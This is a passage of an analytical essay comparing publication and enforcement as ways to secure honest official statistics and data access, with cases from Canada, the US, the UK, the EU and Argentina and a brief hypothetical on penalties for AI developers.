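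The loss of data affected small places most. Statistics Canada's *Data dissemination for NHS standard products* explains that the office withheld estimates for any area with a global non-response rate of 50 per cent or more, because its studies found the bias at that level too large. The rate combines missing households and unanswered questions. The office published standard results for 3,439 of 4,567 municipalities. These held 96.6 per cent of the population that the survey covered, so the loss hardly affected people interested in the large cities. In Saskatchewan, though, only 57.4 per cent of municipalities got results.

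These counts understate the damage, because the office had also relaxed its standard. Statistics Canada notes that it withheld census data for areas where non-response exceeded 25 per cent. The voluntary survey's national non-response rate was 26.1 per cent, so under the census standard the national figures would have been withheld.

The size of the error in the published figures is harder to establish. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, analysed the results and found that they under-represented the very poor and the very rich. Missing both extremes can leave average income roughly right while making a country look more equal than it is. Community Development Halton (2013), a planning body in Ontario, reports that immigration records suggested the survey had overestimated arrivals from the Philippines between 2006 and 2011 by 10,000. Statistics Canada maintained that the estimates for most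 areas were good enough for many users.

A new government restored the compulsory long form for the 2016 census, and response rose above its 2006 level. Response fell when the form became voluntary and recovered when it became compulsory again, which is stronger evidence than a single change would be. Still, Canada's experience was not an experiment, because the sample size and follow-up methods changed along with the legal duty, and the public dispute over the census may have influenced who answered in 2011 and 2016.

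### The American test of 2003

The US Census Bureau designed the American Community Survey to replace the compulsory long form of the census. The survey asks households about subjects such as income, housing and education. In 2002, amid growing concern about privacy, Congress asked what would happen if people could decline to answer. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) describes the test the Bureau then ran.

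The bureau collected answers in three stages. It posted the questionnaire, telephoned households that had not replied, and then sent interviewers to one in three of those that still had not. For the test, it took the samples for March and April 2003, about 140,000 addresses, and divided them among four versions of the posted material. Three quarters of the addresses got one of two versions that described the survey as voluntary, and the rest got one of two that described it as compulsory. All the telephone and doorstep interviewers treated the survey as voluntary, and the bureau did not tell them about the test.

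Griffin and colleagues compared households that received the standard voluntary version with those that were required to respond in the same months of 2002. Cooperation rates in the table below count only households that the bureau reached at that stage.

| | Compulsory (2002) | Voluntary (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by post | 59.5% | 38.8% |
| Cooperation by telephone | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Cooperation with personal visits | 95.6% | 89.0% |
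| Final weighted response rate | nearly 98% | about 93% |
| Share of the initial sample interviewed | 72% | 60% |
| Addresses needed each year for equal reliability | 3.0 million | 3.7 million |
| Projected annual cost | $155 million | $214 million |

Some households still received the old compulsory letter in 2003, as a check on whether people had become less cooperative between the two years. Of these households, 57.3 per cent cooperated by post, so the legal message accounts for about 18.5 of the 20.7 percentage points lost. The telephone and doorstep stages had no such control group.

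The main harm was the added cost. A personal visit cost about ten times as much as an interview by post or telephone, and many more households now needed one. Since interviewers visited only one in three of the remaining addresses, the survey also produced fewer interviews and less reliable estimates. To restore reliability, the bureau would have had to start with 700,000 more addresses a year and spend at least $59.2 million more, an increase of 38 per cent. The Congressional Research Service (2015) cites a later estimate of $66.5 million a year as of 2011.

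Griffin and Raglin (2011), in *Quality Measures Associated with a Voluntary American Community Survey*, reanalysed the test by comparing the voluntary samples with those for the other months of 2003. The final response rate was 97.2 per cent when the survey was mandatory and 93.4 per cent when it was voluntary. They found no sign that response had fallen further among traditionally hard-to-count groups. Postal cooperation fell by roughly a third in every group, from wealthy homeowners to tenants in immigrant neighbourhoods. They cautioned that the months were not assigned at random, although figures for 2002 and 2004 showed no seasonal difference that would explain the result. The test had also attracted little publicity, and a public campaign against the survey might have produced a larger drop.

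With the hypothetical gap of $10,000 between respondents and non-respondents, a response rate of 93.4 per cent produces a bias of $660, close to the $600 for Canada's compulsory census. The American survey stayed accurate without compulsion because interviewers visited people who had not responded by post or telephone. Such visits can make up for much of what an office loses when answers become voluntary, but an office that cannot afford them has to accept fewer interviews or more bias.

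Griffin and colleagues found that respondents completed over 94 per cent of the required questions whether answering was compulsory or voluntary. This counts against the idea that reluctant respondents skip questions, but it does not show whether their answers were true. It therefore only partly answers the objection, sometimes made by opponents of compulsion, that people answer carelessly under threat.

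### The UK's Labour Force Survey

British households may decline the Labour Force Survey, and the response rate fell from 47.6 per cent in mid-2013 to 14.6 per cent a decade later, according to Thomas (2026), in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*. Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing* gives the low point as 17.4 per cent. At either rate, estimates are biased by more than four fifths of any difference between respondents and non-respondents, unless weighting removes the bias. These estimates include the unemployment rate, which the Bank of England uses when it sets interest rates.

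The survey has partly recovered. The ONS reported a response rate of 25.1 per cent in Great Britain for January to March 2026, excluding imputed (estimated) cases. The survey reached 68,845 people in the UK that quarter, up from 29,220 in July to September 2023 (Dojan, 2024, *ONS reports progress on labour force data collection*). The ONS (2026) said in July that the results agreed better with other sources than before, but that differences remained a challenge.

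The ONS intends to replace the survey with the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people answer mainly online. *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), from OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, describes a core questionnaire of about 15 minutes that covers employment and hours, and a larger companion survey that covers everything else. In April 2026, OSR judged that the ONS had fully met four of the twelve recommendations OSR had made and partly met the other eight.

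In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, McKeown and Lambert (2026), who direct economic statistics and social surveys at the ONS, expect to switch the headline figures to the new survey in November 2027 if a further assessment that July supports the move. Until then the ONS must run two of the country's largest household surveys side by side, which they say affects the quality of both. For a time earlier in 2026, the old survey had too few telephone interviewers and completed fewer interviews than planned. This barely changed the headline estimates but affected those for hours worked. The ONS has told the regulator that it proposes not to seek full accreditation again for the old survey's figures.

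This case supports a right to data less clearly than the Canadian and American ones. Answering was already voluntary in 2013, when almost half of people still responded, so the lack of a legal duty cannot by itself explain the fall. People became less willing to take part, and Devereux found that the ONS had cut the number of interviewers. Response then recovered without compulsion. The American test does suggest that a legal duty would have slowed the decline, and an office without one has few ways to maintain response when public willingness and funding fall together. The *Digital Economy Act 2017* could not provide this duty, because it covers records held by public authorities, firms and charities, and gives no power to make householders answer questions.

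### Unused and slow powers

Where surveys are compulsory, the statistical office invokes the legal duty to respond every time it sends out a form. This weakens the objection that an office may never use a right it has on paper, or may use it too late to matter. The Census Bureau planned to approach three million addresses a year for the American Community Survey. In the postal part of the 2003 test, the bureau changed only the wording on the envelopes and enclosed material, playing down the legal duty, and cooperation dropped by almost a third. People respond to being told of the duty, whether or not the bureau ever takes anyone to court. Lowenthal, who writes for the Census Project, reports that material playing down the duty also brought in significantly fewer replies in later tests.

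Repeal is the greater danger for a compulsory survey. Canada's government withdrew the duty to answer despite its chief statistician's objections. The Census Project recounted in 2013 that a US congressman had reintroduced a bill to let people skip all or part of the American Community Survey, which he called "big government at its worst". Legislators hear the complaints before they see the benefits, because each person feels the burden of answering, while the loss of accuracy is spread across everyone who uses the figures.

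The objection has more force for records held by agencies and firms. Congress created the American presumption in January 2019 and, according to the U.S. Code, set a deadline for the regulations to carry it out. In October 2025, the Data Foundation (2025), a Washington non-profit that promotes the use of data in policy, was still calling for overdue regulations on access to data. A statistical agency can request data without these regulations, but it lacks the agreed list of exemptions and the common procedure that would make a refusal hard to defend.

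European statisticians also waited a long time. The European Union adopted its regulation seven years after they published their case for access to private data in November 2017. A firm that resists a request for data can still negotiate for three months before it receives a binding request. That delay matters less for a monthly series that will run for decades than for an emergency, for which the EU has a separate procedure.

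The number of formal demands an office issues is a poor measure of how much these powers achieve. An office may issue few because the possibility of a notice persuades departments to hand over their data when asked informally. But it may also issue few because it expects data holders to ignore them, or because it fears damaging relations with a department it will need next year.

The strength of a legal right to data depends largely on whether the holder loses more by refusing than by complying. In the UK, a department that refuses the statistics authority must give written reasons, which Parliament may then see. That puts pressure on a department with a weak excuse, but less if its minister would find the missing figure more embarrassing than the refusal. The Commission's highest fine, €50,000 for a repeat offence within three years, may be less than a supermarket chain or phone company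 would lose by handing over records it values as trade secrets. Member states can set higher penalties for firms that refuse a national office, and a firm facing one has more reason to settle during the three months of talks.

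## The case for publication without sanctions

A British department that refuses to give statisticians its data risks only embarrassment. People who put publication first think this is often enough, because ministers need voters to re-elect them and lenders to finance the government. If an independent body must publish its findings on a date that ministers cannot move, a minister tempted to hide a deficit or boast about a false figure has to expect exposure. Voters and lenders will then punish the minister, so the body doesn't need the power to impose sanctions.

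The economists Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun turned this argument into a model of government borrowing, which they summarise in VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy*. In the model, governments borrow too much because voters cannot observe how competent their politicians are. In *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof distinguish two motives. A government that may lose the next election cares less about debts that its successor will repay, and a government that borrows more can look more competent than it is. A fiscal council cannot forbid the borrowing, but it can explain how much of a government's apparent success came from debt. Voters can then judge competence more accurately, and borrowing does less to improve the government's reputation. This should weaken the second motive more than the first, since a government that already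 expects to lose office has less to gain from a good reputation.

The argument holds only if voters hear what the council reports and believe it. Most rules on publishing official figures exist to protect that trust.

### Publication rules and the abuses they prevent

A minister who can choose the release date can delay bad unemployment figures until after an election, or release them on a day when bigger news will overshadow them. A calendar announced in advance removes that choice and makes any delay visible. Even a date chosen honestly can cause problems. When the ONS reviewed its calendar in 2017, users complained that labour market figures came out so close to Prime Minister's Questions that members of parliament might debate them before understanding them. Producers who want to depart from the usual release time ask the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which publishes the correspondence,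 as it did when Public Health Scotland made such a request for a report on respiratory viruses in December 2025. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for a body to stop publishing reports, as CAISI did.

Equal access means everyone gets a figure at the same moment. Without it, a trader who sees an inflation figure a minute early can profit at other people's expense, and a ministry that pays for a survey can keep an unwelcome result to itself. Statistics Norway earns about a quarter of its budget from customers, mostly ministries and other public institutions. Sæbø writes in *Statistics of a lifetime* that every contract with them requires the results to be free to everyone at the same time.

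Pre-release access is the usual exception to this rule. A minister who sees a figure the day before can prepare a flattering account of it or arrange a rival announcement, and a leak becomes more likely as more people see the figure. The director of the Royal Statistical Society complained in The Conversation's *In a victory against spin, ministers lose pre-release access to statistics* that 114 people in the UK could see the labour market statistics early by 2017. Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017) mentions a series of suspicious market movements shortly before releases.

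From 1 March 2017 John Pullinger, then National Statistician, cut the number of people with pre-release access to ONS figures and the time they had. Three months later he judged that this was not working and announced that pre-release access would stop on 1 July. Pullinger (2017) argued in *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* that the damage to public trust outweighed any benefit to the public. He gave no measure of that damage, and market movements are only circumstantial evidence of leaks, but the case for early access was not strong either. The authority's chair, Norgrove (2017), agreed in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger* that ministers should not see figures before Parliament and the public.

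Under the new rule, the ONS can still grant early access, but only in exceptional circumstances, and it publishes the details each time. HM Treasury's *Public Sector Finances National Statistics* (2017) explains that Treasury ministers lost early access to the public finance figures, while a small team that helps to compile them kept it. Pullinger's decision covered only the ONS, which leaves a larger gap. Four weeks after the decision took effect, the Department for Education's *Pre-release access list* (2017) for one of the department's releases still gave the education secretary, two other ministers, a special adviser and a range of officials access to the figures up to 24 hours before publication.

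Publishing methods stops a body from choosing the most convenient calculation, because outsiders can repeat the work. In July 2026, NHS England announced that an AI trial at a general practice in Sussex had reduced the number of people queuing on the phone by 29 per cent, but it did not publish the evidence. Two critics complained to OSR, which agreed that this breached its standard on equal access, and NHS England released supporting data in September. The critics' article, Trust the Evidence's *The 29% AI miracle statistic*, reports that the released calculation gives about 27.5 per cent and that the practice was already using AI to manage calls during the baseline period. This is the complainants' side of a case that OSR had not closed, but nobody outside NHS England could have raised either point before the data came out.

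The last rule is to correct mistakes openly. If an office quietly replaces a wrong number, it protects its reputation, but people who have already used the old number may not learn it was wrong. The National Academies advise US agencies to publish their procedures for giving timely notice of errors. The British health department (DHSC) has a more detailed policy, which requires its statisticians to explain why a figure changed and by how much, and to show the original beside the corrected version. Open correction can be painful for an office. James Benford, who runs economic and social statistics at the ONS, told members of parliament in December 2025 that there had been "too many errors and delays", and Beyond the Vote (2025) records that he listed recent corrections to retail sales and the public finances.

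### Letters to ministers

These rules govern the people who produce figures. In the UK, OSR, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, deals with politicians who misquote them. The UK Statistics Authority (2025) counts "publicly challenging the misuse of statistics" as part of the public good that the 2007 Act requires it to serve. OSR cannot fine ministers or force them to withdraw a claim. *Our Interventions Policy* explains that OSR monitors the use of statistics, investigates concerns people raise, and reports publicly when it finds a problem. It handled 219 cases in 2024/25. OSR also reports that it now responds to public concerns in 13 days, down from 27 two years earlier. The faster response matters because a false figure spreads while OSR investigates.

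On 13 March 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published a press release about people who received the health element of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and did not have to look for work. The department claimed that their number had almost quadrupled from 360,000 at the start of the pandemic, "a 383% rise in less than five years". These descriptions are inconsistent, because a 383 per cent rise makes a number nearly five times as large. The comparison was also poor because Universal Credit was replacing older benefits during those years, so some of the apparent newcomers had only moved from one benefit to another.

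OSR wrote to the department, published its concern that the figure was misleading, and urged the department to involve its own statisticians in drafting press releases. The department corrected the release, as Markson (2025) reported on 3 April in *DWP corrects ‘entirely misleading’ Universal Credit claim*. So a public letter was enough to make a large department retract a figure within three weeks. But the government had announced its benefit reforms in the meantime, and the people the original figure had persuaded may never have seen the correction.

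Some departments resist at first. In January 2026 the health department claimed that sunbeds were "as dangerous as smoking". Both cause cancer, but smoking does far more harm. The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected, but the department declined to change what it had published. OSR took up the case, and *The government finally corrects its misleading sunbeds claim* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that by March the department had corrected its announcement, deleted a post and told staff not to repeat the claim.

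A letter also gives a minister's opponents evidence to use in debate. Wales's First Minister claimed in February 2026 that her government had delivered more than 100,000 apprenticeships. Penny Young, interim chair of the UK Statistics Authority, could not impose a penalty, but she wrote to the First Minister that the measure the government had always used for its target gave 92,800. The higher figure included people who had dropped out in the first eight weeks or switched to other training. Shipton's *Eluned Morgan rapped by stats regulator over apprenticeships claim* quotes an opposition spokeswoman who accused the government of missing a target it had already cut from 125,000.

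Parties outside government have been less responsive. Several Conservatives, including their leader, Kemi Badenoch, claimed in 2026 that welfare spending had exceeded income tax receipts "for the first time ever", although it had done so for many years. Young wrote to Badenoch in June, and Full Fact (2026) cites a news agency report that the party planned to correct the document containing the claim. A month later, according to Full Fact's *Have the Conservatives forgotten their promise to correct the record?* (2026), the document and the parliamentary record were unchanged, though one member of parliament had corrected his blog. Unlike a government department, an opposition party does not employ statisticians and press officers who must deal with OSR again the next month, so it can wait for people to lose interest.

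### Comply or explain

Fiscal councils provide a larger test, because dozens of countries have them and almost no council can penalise a government. Many rely on a "comply or explain" duty. If a council judges the growth forecast behind a budget too optimistic, for example, the government must change the forecast or defend it in public. The opposition, journalists and lenders can later compare that defence with what happened. In December 2017 a draft EU directive proposed applying this duty to council assessments of official forecasts, of compliance with fiscal rules, and of whether circumstances justify suspending those rules. However, a government can meet the duty with a bad explanation, and *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) describes experience with it as mixed.

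The same economists tested whether governments with councils forecast better. They used the forecasts that governments of 27 EU countries had submitted to the EU since 1999, and compared country-years with a council to country-years without one. There were roughly 100 of the first kind and 250 of the second. For each, they took the forecast made the year before and subtracted the estimate made the year after:

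error = forecast − outcome

A government that predicts a deficit of 1 per cent of GDP and runs one of 3 per cent has an error of +2, so a positive average means that governments tend to be too optimistic. In the raw data, growth forecasts were less optimistic where a council existed, but only by a little over 0.1 percentage points. The difference was much larger, about 0.7 per cent of GDP, for forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments).

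Countries with councils may differ from others in many ways, so Beetsma and colleagues then ran regressions that controlled for each country's lasting characteristics, shocks that hit all countries in the same year, public debt, the economic cycle and the strength of fiscal rules. They estimated the effect of councils on bias (whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic) and accuracy (how far they miss in either direction). Another regression measured the margin by which governments kept within their spending and deficit limits.

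| Outcome | Estimated effect of a council | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism in growth forecasts (points) | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| Optimism in primary balance forecasts (% of GDP) | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| Size of miss in growth forecasts (points) | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| Size of miss in primary balance forecasts (% of GDP) | −1.13 | 0.60 |
| Margin within fiscal limits (% of GDP) | +1.06 | 0.55 |

Economists usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. None of these estimates reaches that level, though the last two come close and pass it in some alternative versions. The effect on budget accuracy would be large if real, since 1.13 per cent of GDP is about two thirds of the average miss. There is weaker evidence that councils reduce bias, which is the most direct prediction of the reputation argument.

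Beetsma and colleagues suggest why councils seem to matter more for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts. Banks and international organisations also publish growth forecasts, so a government that strays far from them already looks odd. Few outsiders can forecast the budget, because the government holds most of the information. A council therefore adds most where outsiders would otherwise lack the information to check the government's forecasts.

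They also found that governments with stricter fiscal rules made more optimistic budget forecasts, a result statistically much firmer than any of those for councils. Governments facing a tight limit have a reason to predict that they will stay within it. Supporters of publication can cite this finding, which suggests that binding limits may encourage the distortion that councils exist to expose.

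Beetsma and colleagues also conclude that councils help governments keep their fiscal limits largely by improving budget forecasts, but the evidence for this is weaker. They base it on the council's effect no longer being significant once the regression for fiscal limits included forecast errors. If better forecasts explained the effect, the estimate should have shrunk. Instead it rose from 1.06 to 1.27, and it lost significance because its standard error grew from 0.55 to 1.46. The data therefore do not show how councils help governments keep their limits, if they do.

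### Selection

A council may get credit for prudence that the government had already chosen. The regressions adjust for lasting differences between countries, for example if Swedes have always cared more about sound budgets than other Europeans. They cannot adjust for a change in attitude that came at about the same time as the council. To isolate the council's effect, Beetsma and colleagues looked for something that would make a country more likely to have a council without affecting its forecasts in any other way, but they found nothing suitable.

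EU law partly addresses this self-selection problem, because after 2010 it pushed many member states into creating fiscal councils they had not chosen to set up. Beetsma and colleagues compared these councils with ones that governments had created on their own initiative, but had too few cases for a reliable result.

The timing of those reforms could also account for much of the apparent gain in accuracy. Two thirds of the 39 councils that existed worldwide at the end of 2016 dated from after 2007. The financial crisis and the debt crisis that followed threw off budget forecasts far more in some countries than in others, and adjusting for shocks common to all countries cannot capture that difference. A country that set up a council just after missing its forecast badly would probably have missed by less in the following years anyway. Nothing in the study rules out this explanation.

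The findings are consistent with the reputation argument but do little to establish it. Beetsma and colleagues also tested particular features of councils, such as legal independence or a protected budget, instead of just whether a council existed, but could not tell which ones mattered. They warn that pressure from a council might lead governments to hide borrowing through creative accounting, which their data would not show.

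### The early release of the UK's 2025 forecast

The UK government adopts the forecasts of its fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), as the official ones, which gives the OBR a stronger position than "comply or explain" would. Only the Belgian and Dutch institutions share this role, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The OBR publishes alongside the chancellor's Budget, so the timing of its release matters to Parliament and financial markets.

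On 26 November 2025 people outside the OBR obtained its forecast before the chancellor delivered the Budget it described. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) attributes this to a technical misconfiguration of its website that left the document without proper protection. In the *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), written that day, the OBR's chair apologised to the Treasury Committee, took full responsibility and announced an investigation. The non-executive members of the OBR's board conducted the investigation and reported on 1 December, and Hughes resigned the same day. PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* quotes the investigators' view that the leak had done "heavy damage" to the OBR's reputation.

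No court or regulator had penalised him, but he lost his job within a week because a body that depends on its reputation had broken a basic rule of publication and then published a harsh account of its failure. This supports the claim that reputation can discipline people without sanctions, though here it disciplined the watchdog rather than the government.

The aftermath also tested whether a council can survive a bad mistake. The OBR's two remaining senior members led it until a successor arrived, and reported that no minister or official had pressed them to change their analysis. By law, the government needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss any of the OBR's senior members. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel as chair in July 2026, after complaining that the Treasury had taken more than six months to nominate anyone. ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond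 and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026) reports that Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who had advised the investigators, joined the oversight board in November.

One consequence was that the OBR became less separate from government. On the cyber centre's advice, it now publishes its market-sensitive reports on the government's website, and in March 2026 the Treasury uploaded the forecast on its behalf. The government's site is more secure, but a fiscal council that relies on the department it scrutinises to upload its reports has given up some control over their release.

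### When publicity binds

Hungary is the standard counterexample. Its fiscal council began work in 2009 with a professional staff and no power over the budget. A government with a two-thirds majority in parliament took office in 2010, and the council criticised its budget plans. Parliament then cut off the council's funding, and the staff lost their jobs. Its replacement had three members: the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair chosen by the country's president. The new constitution requires this council's consent to the budget, a formal power the original lacked, but Hungary had removed the analysts who made the original troublesome.

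The government had read what the council published, but publicity failed because nobody who could hurt the government took the council's side. The government did not need opposition votes, the next election was years away, and cutting the council's budget did it less damage than enduring the criticism. Beetsma and colleagues class Hungary's council among those that governments created under external pressure, which they presume have weaker political support at home. They list a single Hungarian council, dating from 2009, so their regressions probably count the period after the purge as years with a council.

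The OBR had more protection when it was at its weakest. The government had already fixed the OBR's budget in cash terms for the next two years, and a parliamentary committee could block the dismissal of its leaders. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee also strongly supported its independence in April 2026. These protections don't make a government obey a forecast, but they mean that a chancellor who wanted to silence the OBR would have to do so in front of members of parliament who read its reports and question its staff.

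A body without sanctions therefore needs readers who can impose consequences, and funding that the people it criticises cannot quickly withdraw. Accident investigators, who can only recommend changes, depend on readers in much the same way. The British cases suggest that publicity also works better when a correction is easy to accept. It is more likely to correct a press release than a budget, because withdrawing a bad number causes a department only slight embarrassment, whereas accepting a gloomier forecast may force a government to raise taxes or cut spending.

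## The case for enforcement powers

Hungary's government found it easier to dismantle its fiscal council than to heed it. People who put enforcement powers first expect others to act the same way whenever the stakes are high. A minister who might lose an election over a deficit, or a firm that might lose a product launch over a test result, can tolerate a critical letter. A law requiring honest figures or open records constrains them only if they face a penalty for breaking it.

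### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave this argument its standard form in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. Someone who considers breaking a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The rule deters if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Detection here has to include everything up to the punishment, because a breach that the authorities discover and then forgive costs nothing.

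Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer discovers just before a launch that its model's safeguards are weak. Telling an outside evaluator would delay the launch and cost €40 million. The developer has an annual turnover of €5 billion, the law caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, or €150 million, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The expected penalty for saying nothing is €15 million, so the developer does better by keeping quiet. Legislators could change this by raising the cap above 8 per cent of turnover, the level at which the expected penalty would equal the €40 million cost of disclosure. They could also let inspectors test the model themselves. If that raised the chance of detection to 30 per cent, the existing cap would be high enough, because the expected penalty would be €45 million.

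Damage to reputation counts towards the penalty. If exposure would also cost the developer €100 million in lost customers, it stands to lose €250 million in all, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 27 per cent to 16 per cent. Supporters of publication and supporters of enforcement therefore disagree partly about how much exposure alone costs the culprit, though both approaches depend on somebody first discovering the breach.

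The formula can mislead because it treats an organisation as one person. A finance minister who hides a deficit keeps the votes, while taxpayers pay the fine, perhaps after the minister has left office. The UK's Digital Economy Act reduces this problem in firms by also holding directors liable if they consented to the breach. The formula also leaves out habit and respect for the law. American households returned far more survey forms when the covering letter said they had to, although presumably few had worked out the odds of prosecution. Calculated deterrence probably matters most for a small number of well-advised organisations with a lot to gain, such as finance ministries and AI developers.

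### From survey fines to recalls

A fine for refusing to answer is the weakest of the usual powers. In England and Wales, a court can fine a householder up to £1,000 for not completing the census. This is enough to make most people comply, since refusing gains them only a little time and privacy. A fixed fine works less well against a large firm with valuable data, which is the weakness of the EU's €50,000 limit on fines.

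A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can issue one to an airline or a manufacturer and, if the recipient refuses, ask a federal court to enforce it. If the recipient defies the court, the judge can hold it in contempt and keep raising the penalty until refusing costs more than complying. But investigators have to persuade the court to hear the case and wait for it to act.

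A subpoena also relies on the holder to search its own files, using a request written by someone who has not seen them. Inspectors can look for themselves. Accident investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders instead of asking the airline to describe them, and an evaluator that runs its own tests on an AI model does something similar. Inspection increases the chance of detecting violations, which a bigger fine does not do.

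Fines for false data are harder to impose than fines for failing to supply data, because the authority has to establish the true figure and, under most laws, show that somebody was at least careless. The fine also needs to grow with the error, because otherwise anybody who intends to lie has a reason to lie on a large scale.

The strongest enforcement power is the power to keep a product off the market. An aircraft maker must satisfy the aviation regulator before it can sell a new type of aircraft, so the maker loses sales if a test result is missing, and the regulator does not have to discover the omission. Withdrawing a product after its release is harder because it also harms customers who have come to depend on it. Neither power has a close equivalent that can be used against a government that publishes false statistics.

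### An access right that a court would not enforce

The US Congress relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, to audit the executive. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney chaired a group that drew up the Bush administration's energy policy, and two House Democrats asked GAO to find out whom the group had met and what it had cost. GAO had a statutory right to agency records. If it was refused, the statute allowed it to send a formal demand, report the refusal to the president and Congress, and then sue. The president or his budget director could block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair government operations, but neither did.

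Cheney refused, and GAO sued on 22 February 2002, the first time it had gone to court to obtain records from the executive. On 9 December the court dismissed the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*, it held that the head of GAO, David Walker, had not suffered the kind of personal or institutional injury that allows a court to settle a dispute between Congress and the executive. CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep* quotes the judge as writing that "no court has ever before granted what the comptroller general seeks". The court did not decide whether GAO was entitled to the records.

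GAO thought the judge had misread his main precedent, *Raines v. Byrd*. In that case, members of Congress had asked the courts to strike down a statute, whereas GAO was trying to carry one out. GAO also pointed out that, oddly, the ruling left private citizens with more power to enforce their rights to government information than the official Congress had assigned to obtain it. But GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress restated GAO's right to records and its authority to sue for them, though a statute cannot remove the constitutional limits on which disputes a court may hear.

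GAO had a clear right and a procedure for enforcing it. The refusal was public, so detection was certain, but the penalty in the deterrence condition was zero. The Congressional Research Service warned that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive, since an agency that doubts GAO can win in court has less reason to settle.

The ruling came from one district court in an unusually political case, so it is limited evidence against access rights. It is a warning mainly to bodies that need records from their own government, as statistical offices and fiscal councils do. The judge was worried about settling a dispute between two branches of government, which is not a concern when a public body sues an airline or a software company. An AI evaluation body with a statutory right to test a private firm's model would therefore have a better chance in court.

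### Eurostat's visits and fines

Euro area governments report their deficits and debts to Eurostat. Before the Greek crisis, Eurostat could question the figures but had little power to check the accounts behind them. In 2005, after an earlier round of Greek revisions, the European Commission proposed something close to an audit power, but member states refused until 2010. Eurostat may now send a mission to inspect the accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security funds when it identifies a serious risk to the quality of a country's figures.

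A 2011 regulation added fines for euro-area countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. The Commission investigates and recommends a fine, and the Council, which represents the member states, decides whether to impose it. The fine cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of the country's GDP. The Commission starts from 5 per cent of the misstatement's effect on the deficit or the debt, whichever is larger, and adjusts for the seriousness of the case and the country's conduct.

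The EU's budget rules had made this problem worse. They threaten penalties for excessive deficits, which gives governments more to gain from reporting smaller ones. This is consistent with Beetsma and colleagues' finding linking strict fiscal rules to optimistic forecasts. Any institution that penalises governments for bad figures therefore also has reason to penalise misreporting.

In July 2015 the Council of the European Union (2015) imposed the first fine, charging Spain €18.93 million. The audit office of the Valencia region had left health spending out of the accounts, so the deficit that Spain reported in March 2012 was too low. The European Commission (2015) found the office seriously negligent, partly because a regional court of auditors had already publicly described the problem and nobody had corrected the figures. Spain's cooperation with the investigation and the corrected figures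 it sent Eurostat in 2012 counted in its favour. The fine was about 1 per cent of the maximum that the regulation allowed for an economy of Spain's size, which was a little over €2 billion.

Spain asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the decision. It disputed that any infringement had occurred and argued, among other things, that the investigators had breached its rights of defence and its right to good administration. One complaint was that Eurostat staff who had visited Spain to check its figures later worked on the formal investigation. In December 2017 the Court rejected Spain's case and upheld the fine.

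Austria followed in May 2018, with a fine of €26.82 million because the region of Salzburg had misreported its debt. The fine was less than 4 per cent of the maximum.

Eurostat's powers have therefore held up in court, unlike GAO's, since a court upheld a penalty against a government that had supplied bad data. It is much less clear whether they deter misreporting. Both EU cases involved a regional authority's bookkeeping, not a national finance ministry that set out to mislead its lenders, which was what had alarmed the EU about Greece. There may have been no such case because the threat of inspection works, because ministries have found subtler methods, or because the Council, whose members are governments that report deficits, is reluctant to fine one of them. The Spanish fine also came more than three years after the false report, and Spain was liable for it rather than the negligent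 office.

### The IMF's censure of Argentina

Members of the IMF promise to supply it with economic data, including price indices and national accounts. On 1 February 2013, six years after the Argentine government took over the country's price index, the IMF's board censured Argentina for inaccurate figures on inflation and growth, the first time it had done this to a member. The censure carried no fine, but it was the first step in a procedure that could bar Argentina from borrowing, then suspend its votes and finally expel it.

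A bar on borrowing was a weak threat at the time, because Argentina had repaid the IMF in 2006 and did not want another loan. The false index also saved the government a good deal of money. Some of its bonds paid interest linked to the official inflation rate, so understating inflation reduced what it owed. Independent economists had made the discrepancy obvious to everyone, but the government still gained financially from the false figures.

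The government responded to the censure in February 2014 by introducing a new national price index, which put inflation at 3.7 per cent for January alone, and it soon revised down its estimate of growth. But the new index also came to diverge from private estimates. It showed inflation of about 24 per cent for 2014, while the average of the private estimates that opposition legislators published was about 38 per cent.

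The fuller repair came after the election of President Macri, who took office in December 2015 and put Jorge Todesca in charge of the statistics institute. The previous government had fined Todesca and other economists for publishing their own inflation estimates. The institute suspended its price index and issued a new one in June 2016, and the IMF lifted the censure that November.

The censure probably helped to bring about the 2014 index, which appeared while the IMF was setting deadlines for remedies. Argentina was also negotiating with foreign creditors that year and wanted to borrow abroad again. The drift of the new index suggests that the government wanted the appearance of a repair more than an accurate figure. Macri's government wanted an accurate figure, and the censure gave it a list of faults to correct. When the IMF lifted the censure, it publicly confirmed that Argentina had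 corrected them. This kind of sanction seems better at helping a government that has already decided to reform than at changing the behavior of one that has not.

### The EU's powers over AI developers

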